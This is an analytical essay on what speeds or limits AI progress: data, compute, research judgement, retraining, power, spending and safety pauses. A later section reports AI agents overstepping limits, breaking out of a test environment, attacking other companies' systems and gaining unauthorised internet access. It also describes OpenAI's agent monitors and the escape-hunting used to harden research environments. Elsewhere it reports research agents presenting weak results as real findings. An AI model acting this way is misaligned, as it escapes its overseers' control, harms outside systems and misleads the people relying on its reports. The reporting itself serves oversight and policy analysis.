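Cursor's model earns a positive expected reward for showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so it learns to show nothing otherwise. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions to it and trains the next one on them. When Cursor described this process, each round took one and a half to two hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

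One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected, which improves the product but is not the same as learning to write better code.

This method works best when users judge the result quickly. They can judge a suggested line of code within seconds. When an agent rewrites a large program, someone may not find a bug until weeks later, and by then it is hard to tell which of the agent's thousands of steps caused it. Users also reward answers they like, which may include confident but wrong ones. As agents take on longer projects, each chip-hour of use may therefore yield less reliable feedback than it did with short suggestions.

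Developers can't train on everything that passes through their systems. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on the conversations of consumers who allowed it, but the change did not cover its services for businesses, which provide most of its revenue. Under such terms, a developer may get very little training data from the customers who bring in the most money.

Companies can buy data instead. Contractors write difficult tasks, experts grade the answers, and specialist firms build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise and a program checks the result. In 2025 TechCrunch relayed a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. A developer with enough money can therefore get data without having many users. Even developers with many users have to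 buy examples of work that their customers don't do or don't share.

### How much progress comes from data

Data matters to the whole cycle if models cannot improve much without more of it. The Chinchilla scaling law suggests how large this limit could be. For Chinchilla itself, the formula splits the reducible error into about 0.08 from the model's limited size and 0.16 from its limited data. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would remove only the first part, about a third of the total.

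Cunningham and colleagues therefore include data as a possible bottleneck in their model of AI progress. In support, they cite a 2025 model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Xia of how data lets machines take over work. The economic loop could relieve a data shortage, since higher output pays for more data collection. But automation might also reduce one source of data. Once agents do most of the work in a field, people produce fewer new examples of how to do it, and the developer needs programs or experts to judge whether the agents' own examples are good.

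AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in 2025, arguing that most algorithmic progress is data progress, meaning that models now need less compute to reach a given level of performance largely because developers train them on better data. If he is right, a laboratory that invents clever architectures but has no better data should improve slowly, and part of what researchers measure as better algorithms comes from the work of the people and programs that selected, wrote or generated the training text.

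The main objection is that a laboratory could get around a data shortage with better algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Ho and colleagues' study of language models finds that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that new methods let a model learn more from the same data. In the Chinchilla formula, for example, a method that makes each token as useful as ten would nearly halve the error due to limited data.

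Other evidence counts against a strong version of Millidge's claim. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the switch to transformers and to better-balanced scaling. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 31 times as fast, although the rules did not let them change the training data. Neither result is conclusive, because Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data selection, and a contest with fixed data cannot show how much improving the data would have added. Both results are also based on how well a model predicts text, while carefully chosen data may help more with skills such as coding or reasoning.

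The feedback cycle depends heavily on where better data comes from. If AI models can filter old text and generate useful new problems, improving data is part of the research loop and needs mainly compute. If it takes more experts and customers, data improves only as fast as developers can pay people or attract users. Mathematics and coding are closer to the first case, because a program can check many of the answers. In work such as management or medical care, evidence of success often arrives late and belongs to someone other than the developer.

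### Whether customers gain enough to keep paying

Revenue can grow quickly for a while even if customers gain little, because many are still experimenting. That growth is harder to sustain if the spending does not improve their results. Three sets of figures suggest that AI use is spreading faster than its benefits to customers.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. That increase is much smaller than the 14-fold rise in Anthropic's revenue, so most of the new money must have come from firms that started using a lot more AI or switched from another supplier, rather than from firms adopting AI for the first time. Anthropic's sales are also concentrated. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spent at least $100,000 a year on its services, and about 250 spent $10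 million or more.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that many companies had started paying for agents without yet seeing a return. The benefits may still have grown at companies that already reported an effect, because this measure counts a 1% gain the same as a 5% gain.

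In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If the two figures describe the same programmers, each doubling of coding activity brought only about 19% more releases. Testing, review and decisions about what to build did not speed up as much as coding, and users did not want proportionally more software.

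Weak returns of this kind may not reduce AI revenue immediately. A company may pay for agents because they save its programmers time, or because it fears falling behind competitors that use them. At $0.30 for an hour's work, even code that is rarely released can be worth buying. But AI developers' chip contracts run for years, while most of their customers can leave within weeks. To meet its contracts, Anthropic needs its customers to more than double their spending within about two years, which is unlikely unless the extra code and documents eventually contribute to what those customers sell.

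## Limits inside research, from experiments to human judgement

AI has sped up coding more than testing or deciding what to build, and slower steps can similarly limit research inside a laboratory. Agents can multiply the number of researchers, but those researchers still need chips for their experiments and good judgement about which experiments to run.

### A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips

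A shortage of one input matters less if another can take its place. Economists measure how easily this happens with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). Suppose research effort R depends equally on experimental compute K and the number of researchers L:

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, which makes R equal to 1. The number of researchers then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

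| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Extra researchers can make up for missing compute when σ is above 1, because the two inputs are then substitutes. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort, however many researchers are added. At a σ of 0.5, ten times as many researchers raise effort to 1.82 times its starting level, and another tenfold increase in researchers adds only 9%.

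Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often use estimates of σ from other industries. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case and argues against it. One estimate for US manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited number of AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today. Estimates from across the economy put the limit between about two and a hundred times today's speed.

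### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over this period, researchers became much more expensive relative to compute. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should therefore use much more compute per researcher. If the relative price of researchers doubles, compute per researcher should rise by a factor of 2^σ.

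Companies bought far more compute per researcher, and the first version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, when the price of researchers doubles relative to that of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of chips. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to their company's largest training runs. A company with 300 units of research compute can run three experiments of 100 units each. If its research compute and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can still run only three, because each now needs 1,000 units. Experiments became more expensive for this reason, even though computation became cheaper. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable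 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The two results imply different things once AI can do all the research. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed hardware can accelerate without limit as long as the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone would have been enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

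Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI work out the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The return to research must then be multiplied by one third. Their figures for OpenAI imply a return of about 0.96, which falls to 0.32 after this adjustment. Their higher estimates, from counts of published papers, also fall below 1.

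Whitfill and Wu got similar pairs of estimates when they left out 2024, used only data since 2020 or looked at DeepMind alone. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but the estimate is now below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a high one at roughly 300 times the starting effort.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu did not have separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different split. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would not change, but if it varied over time, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption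 is especially damaging to the second version, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of large experiments constant. But if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously.

### Getting more from the same compute

Forethought argues that research needs experiments rather than chips directly, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many experimental models of a given capability on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that past algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. When σ is 1, these gains in efficiency could undo the whole threefold reduction in the return to research, because the number of experiments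 would grow along with the number of AI researchers.

Sceptics can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that a laboratory with fixed chips cannot run more of those. Forethought answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew over those years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

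Laboratories could also learn more from small experiments, but some algorithms, such as transformers, show their full advantage only at scale. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

Better judgement could save compute by avoiding uninformative experiments. According to *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025), how much it saves depends on whether similar ideas tend to give similar results. If they do, a good researcher can rule out many ideas after a few tests. But if the quality of each idea is random, nobody can predict which will work, and progress depends entirely on how many a laboratory can test. Results in research on training methods are at least somewhat predictable, since the best model on TasteVal matched the experts with much less compute.

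Estimates from manufacturing measure what happens when a factory has more workers, not more intelligent ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. The manufacturing data also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change the ratio by a factor of thousands.

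Forethought concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, complementarity matters little at first but much more as the number of researchers grows. A hundred times as many researchers would raise effort sixfold at the lower value and tenfold at the upper one, while 100,000 times as many would raise it 20-fold and 316-fold. The conclusion rests partly on the author's sense of what a laboratory could do with unlimited researchers, and the author calls the methods rough.

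Ho and Whitfill propose replacing such judgements with experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve algorithms. If those with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, chips would be a weak constraint. Another would test how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones. A third would hold either the algorithms or the training data fixed to measure how much past progress came from data, which may be harder to automate. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as a leading laboratory's training run, so few organisations could carry them out.

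Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could run a cheaper version of the test by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. METR saw no evident bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, but the company was still adding both chips and staff, so its recent record can't replace a test with fixed compute.

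### Why acceleration may come in spurts

Even if experiments are plentiful, AI may speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use 50 units of compute. AI repeatedly halves the compute needed for the second process but can't improve the first.

| Times AI has halved the second cost | Second cost | Total cost | Latest gain in overall efficiency |
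|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

AI achieves the same proportional improvement each time, but overall efficiency can at most double. The result is one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, and it can look like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts.

At the start of this example, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Suppose each 1% rise in overall efficiency improves models enough to speed up work on that process by 2%, and each 1% improvement in the process also directly speeds up its own further improvement by 0.3%. The total elasticity is then 0.3 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.3, so the process improves at an accelerating rate. After two halvings, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by only 0.2%. The total elasticity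 falls to 0.7, and the acceleration ends even though the AI is no worse at its work.

A spurt can also end because the process AI is improving reaches a natural limit, as with a kernel that already runs at half of its chip's maximum efficiency. Even if the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve improved had taken no time to run, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where improvements are easy to check, such as getting better answers from existing models. A new spurt of progress could begin whenever AI becomes useful for a part of the work that was slowing the rest, and several spurts close together would be hard to distinguish from steady acceleration.

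### The apple-picking model

A single area of research can also contain ideas that agents find easily and others that they can't find at all. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare these ideas to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. Agents pick quickly but reach only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

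h × e^(−a×x − b×y) + (1 − h) × e^(−a×x)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples. For each million dollars spent on them, people find about a tenth of the remaining apples, and agents find the ones they can reach at five times that rate.

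| Spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 18% | 25% |
| $5 million | 39% | 37% |
| $10 million | 63% | 40% |
| $20 million | 86% | 40% |

In this example, the first $2 million spent on agents achieves as much as $2.9 million spent on people, but another $2 million on agents would add only as much as about $1.3 million spent on people. The best plan is therefore to spend the first $2 million on agents and everything after that on people. These diminishing returns also mean that a laboratory can't replace two researchers by running a model twice, even if the model does as well as one researcher.

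In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump. Once agents have found the ideas within their reach, human progress continues at its old rate from a better starting point. In the Jones equation, by contrast, more AI research keeps raising the speed of progress because the equation treats all ideas as alike.

Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that, in March 2026, an agent's work on well-studied optimisation problems was worth between a week and a month of professional effort. Over two days, Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and cut the time needed to train a small language model by about 11%, mostly by adjusting settings. One of the largest speedups on the AlgoTune benchmark was 142-fold, but the agent got it by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast library. In METR's later NanoGPT study, the agents' progress roughly levelled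 off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors had kept finding improvements for two years.

The jumps could still add up to self-sustaining acceleration if the ideas that agents find make the next agents more capable. Suppose that making agents one step more capable lets them find two more ideas, and that 1.5 ideas are enough to make the next generation one step more capable. Agents then keep improving without human help. If the next step yields only one idea, they stall until people find more of the ideas that agents can't. The result depends on how many useful ideas lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which nobody can count in advance.

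The model is probably too pessimistic about AI as a whole because it leaves out two effects. Deep human discoveries create new easy problems for agents, such as tuning a new optimiser. AI also assists people with their own research, as METR found at Anthropic, so it can help them make deep discoveries.

### Deciding what to research

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting their results and choosing what to try next. If agents do all the engineering but people still have to make the research decisions, the speed of those decisions limits progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones makes the same point about every scientific field. He argues that AI's effect depends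 on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff with what Claude would have done at the same points. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better in 64% of cases. Models from 2025 scored about 50%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The comparison used moments when the human choice had clear room for improvement. This favours the model, because another researcher might also have beaten many of those choices, so the rise is more informative than the 64% itself. But choosing a better next step in someone else's project requires less judgement than choosing the project or recognising that it has failed.

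In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to answer each question and write a paper. It had internet access, but the original results were not online. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

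Having the original authors judge the agent's work avoids two weaknesses of sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, as several earlier projects had done. Anonymous review can be inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise the one that gets in. The original authors had spent months on the same question, so they could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress.

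The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

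The agents also had good warning that their work was inadequate. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human authors later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This suggests that a supervisor who told an agent to start over on the first day might have got much more from it. It would also explain how AI can speed up a laboratory while producing few results on its own.

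Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5, which the researchers planned to test. The results are good evidence that models' engineering skill was well ahead of their research judgement in mid-2026, but they can't show how quickly the gap is closing.

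Models do better on TasteVal, where feedback quickly exposes a poor choice. In an open-ended project, the researcher also has to decide what would count as a good answer, and an agent has no score to show that it is working on an uninteresting version of the question.

### Narrow progress without broad progress

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capability from the narrower skill of improving algorithms. Only the narrower skill appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so the research loop could grow stronger even if broad capability improved slowly.

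Both capabilities may still benefit from better algorithms, but by different amounts. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% less time than the last but adds 30% less broad capability, the speed of broad progress is multiplied by 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, with each doubling. Broad progress then slows down while research accelerates. If the gain shrank by only 10% per doubling, the factor would be about 1.13 and broad progress would accelerate too.

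The gains could shrink in this way if broad capabilities, which are harder to check automatically, need data that better algorithms can't supply. Checkable tasks can also overstate the skill they are supposed to measure. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

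Narrow and broad progress may also stay closely linked. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that current AI is becoming more reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few. If that continues, improvements that help research will often help customers too.

A single discovery could spread the benefits of narrow research more widely. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating the model while people use it. An agent might find such a method while trying to raise a benchmark score, and it could then help models learn management or medicine, where examples are scarce. But the algorithm would probably be one of the harder discoveries, and agents have contributed few ideas of that depth. People may have to discover it, with agents running their experiments.

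## Limits outside research, from chips and power to safety pauses

To benefit from a better training method, a developer has to train a new model with it, and customers have to use that model before it brings in money for more chips. The chips also require factories, buildings and electricity. Each step takes time, and shortages, local opposition or a developer's own safety rules can delay it further.

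### How long each link takes

Improvements to code are the quickest. AlphaEvolve needs only days of automated experiments to speed up a kernel. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026) cites a Yahoo Finance assessment that if Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model beyond January 2027, the effects might appear in the second half of that year. This suggests that a new base model takes six months or more to affect a developer's revenue.

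Hardware is the slowest to expand. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and presumably relies on suppliers who already have sites and power. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

| Step | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Days | AlphaEvolve at Google |
| Training a leading model | About three months | Forethought, for early 2025 |
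| Earning money from a new base model | Six months or more after pretraining starts | Yahoo Finance, on Anthropic |
| Getting computing capacity | 12 to 18 months after ordering | Anthropic's purchases |
| Building a chip factory | More than three years | TSMC in Arizona |

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how strong the loops are but not on how long they take. A loop can therefore be strong and still add little for years. Suppose one loop makes models 50% more capable every three months, while another makes them ten times as capable every four years. The first multiplies capability by 5.1 a year and the second by an average of only 1.8. The second adds nothing until the four years are up, by which time the first has multiplied capability more than 600-fold. This is partly why Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research loop.

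Developers order chips based on the revenue they expect, so the chips that arrive in 2027 depend mostly on what companies expected in 2025 and 2026. If research suddenly sped up, a developer could use its new income to outbid others for existing chips long before it could increase the world's supply.

### Training time in a fast research loop

If AI did all the research, new methods might arrive faster than a developer could train models to use them. On Forethought's median assumptions, algorithmic efficiency (A) would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. This corresponds to a total elasticity E of 1.2, since the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1) and five doublings of A multiply that rate by 2^(5 × 0.2), or 2.

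For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. This requires one more doubling of efficiency, which lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. The pace of the cycle then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would be enough without retraining, the developer needs two. Retraining therefore slows the fastest scenarios the most, but progress still accelerates.

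This analysis assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start. In that simulation, AI takes over research when a training run still takes 100 days and efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months the equations take to reach infinity.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
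|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Waiting explains only part of the slowdown. In the versions with retraining, training takes half of the compute that would otherwise go to finding better algorithms, which by itself doubles the time. When the first run takes 30 days, this loss of compute accounts for nearly all of the slowdown.

Forethought describes the work as rough. The simulation leaves out improvements that don't need a new base model, such as better tools, faster inference and perhaps fine-tuning. These could keep research accelerating between training runs. If developers have already cut their training runs to a month or less by the time AI takes over research, the time needed for retraining would do much less to prevent a very fast acceleration.

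### Memory, power and local opposition

The supply of hardware and electricity may limit compute before finance does. An AI chip needs very fast memory right next to its processor, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A memory shortage limits the supply of complete AI chips no matter how many processors are made. New memory factories take years to build, and until they open, higher prices mostly determine who gets the existing supply.

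Data centres also have to wait for power. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and the grid operator may need to build lines and substations before connecting it. Elon Musk's company xAI avoided some of this wait in Memphis in 2024 by installing gas turbines on the site. It put the data centre in an existing factory building and had the first 100,000 chips running in about four months. But turbines also take time to make, and residents of Memphis objected to the pollution.

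Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 12% of what four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The two figures don't cover the same kinds of spending, but they suggest that opposition has so far removed only a small part of the planned capacity. It could affect timing more, since a company that moves a project has to find a new site and join a new queue for power.

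### Can spending on compute keep outgrowing the economy?

Even with enough factories and power stations, compute spending cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we 'run out of GDP'" and cite forthcoming work by Halperin, one of the nine economists.

The four cloud companies' spending plans for 2026 came to a little over 2% of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. If their spending kept growing at its 2026 rate of 77% a year, it would equal a tenth of today's US economy within two and a half years and all of it in under seven. Spending growth has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

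Compute would still grow after that, because chips get cheaper. If the cost of renting compute fell by its historical 30% a year and spending grew by only 5%, the compute purchased would grow about 1.5-fold a year, down from more than threefold recently. At that rate, growth in training compute would add about 2.6 ECI points a year, compared with 10.5 points at fivefold growth.

There is little sign so far that AI is making the economy grow fast enough to avoid this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. The executives may be underestimating recent models, but even gains ten times as large would not support spending that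 grows by three quarters every year.

AI companies could collect more of the value they already create. In a study that is also part of Cunningham's evidence, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that consumers gain substantially more than the companies earn. Higher prices or more advertising could pay for some further growth in compute, but only until the companies had captured most of that value.

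### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Developers have also slowed themselves down. In July 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it soon restored a limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

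OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

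A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). This pause interrupted the research loop much more directly than the first one, because OpenAI's researchers lost access to their best AI assistants as well as their training runs.

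During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

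The new safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI now monitors agents with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory that monitored all its agents could therefore run about 17% fewer. If λ is 0.5 and agents do all the research, progress slows by about 9% for as long as the monitoring continues, whereas a two-week pause loses about 4% of one year's progress. The actual slowdown from monitoring is smaller because people still do much of the research, and OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon.

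OpenAI has also held back a finished model. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In early November OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates as "critical" in cybersecurity, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

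### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic's earlier pauses mostly affected releases and particular kinds of training. It held back Mythos from February to June 2026. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's latest delay comes at the start of model development. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. In his explanation, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident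 had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

During the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. The transfers could slow research for longer than the delay lasts, unless the employees return to their old work in January.

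At Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks of progress adds about 3.3 points to its index. The delay should reduce progress by less than that, because smaller-scale research continues and the later training run can use the findings. Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time, but nowhere near all of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's S-1 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The stronger objection is that the delay did not affect what Anthropic was selling. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, so customers and investors had little reason to notice that a training run had not started.

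### Which link each brake slows

| Brake | Main link it slows | What can continue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Training | Smaller runs, other research and products | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's second pause | Training and research | Work without its frontier models | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Research | Everything, with fewer agents per chip | In force |
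| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deployment | Internal use, under OpenAI's security rules | No release reported |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Training | Smaller-scale research and product releases | Until January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos | Deployment | Internal use | In force |

Limiting deployment mainly weakens the economic loop and can even free chips for research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to deployment would slow revenue growth and compute purchases, but those effects take at least a year to reach the supply of chips.

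A training pause delays the next model, but researchers can keep improving their methods with the current one. If they save up good ideas during the pause, the next run may bring a larger improvement than usual. Limits on the internal use of models slow the research loop most directly and are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

### Rules that would make every developer wait

Under one of Amodei's proposals for US law, a company that trained a substantially stronger model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would have limited exemptions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists this principle as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei compares to the control rods that slow a nuclear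 reactor.

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is. If a new model makes research u times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of W days loses

W × (1 − 1/u) days of progress

If u is 1.3, the 14-day rule delays research by about three days and a 90-day rule by about three weeks. If u is 10, the delays are nearly 13 days and 81 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on a laboratory whose models improve gradually, but would slow one whose newest model was suddenly far better at research.

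A fixed wait also sets a minimum time between generations that build on each other. With a 90-day wait, a developer could complete at most about four of these a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. Ord's analysis implies that capability would then stay finite on every date, although it could still grow extremely fast. The limit would work only if companies obeyed it and the old model could not make comparable improvements by itself. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's version has another weakness, because the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

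Amodei also wants the law to directly limit how fast the most powerful models advance. It could restrict the compute companies use to improve capabilities, or prohibit them from training and deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second approach and would let regulators set the levels. A compute limit is easier to define, but it would become looser every year as algorithms improved.

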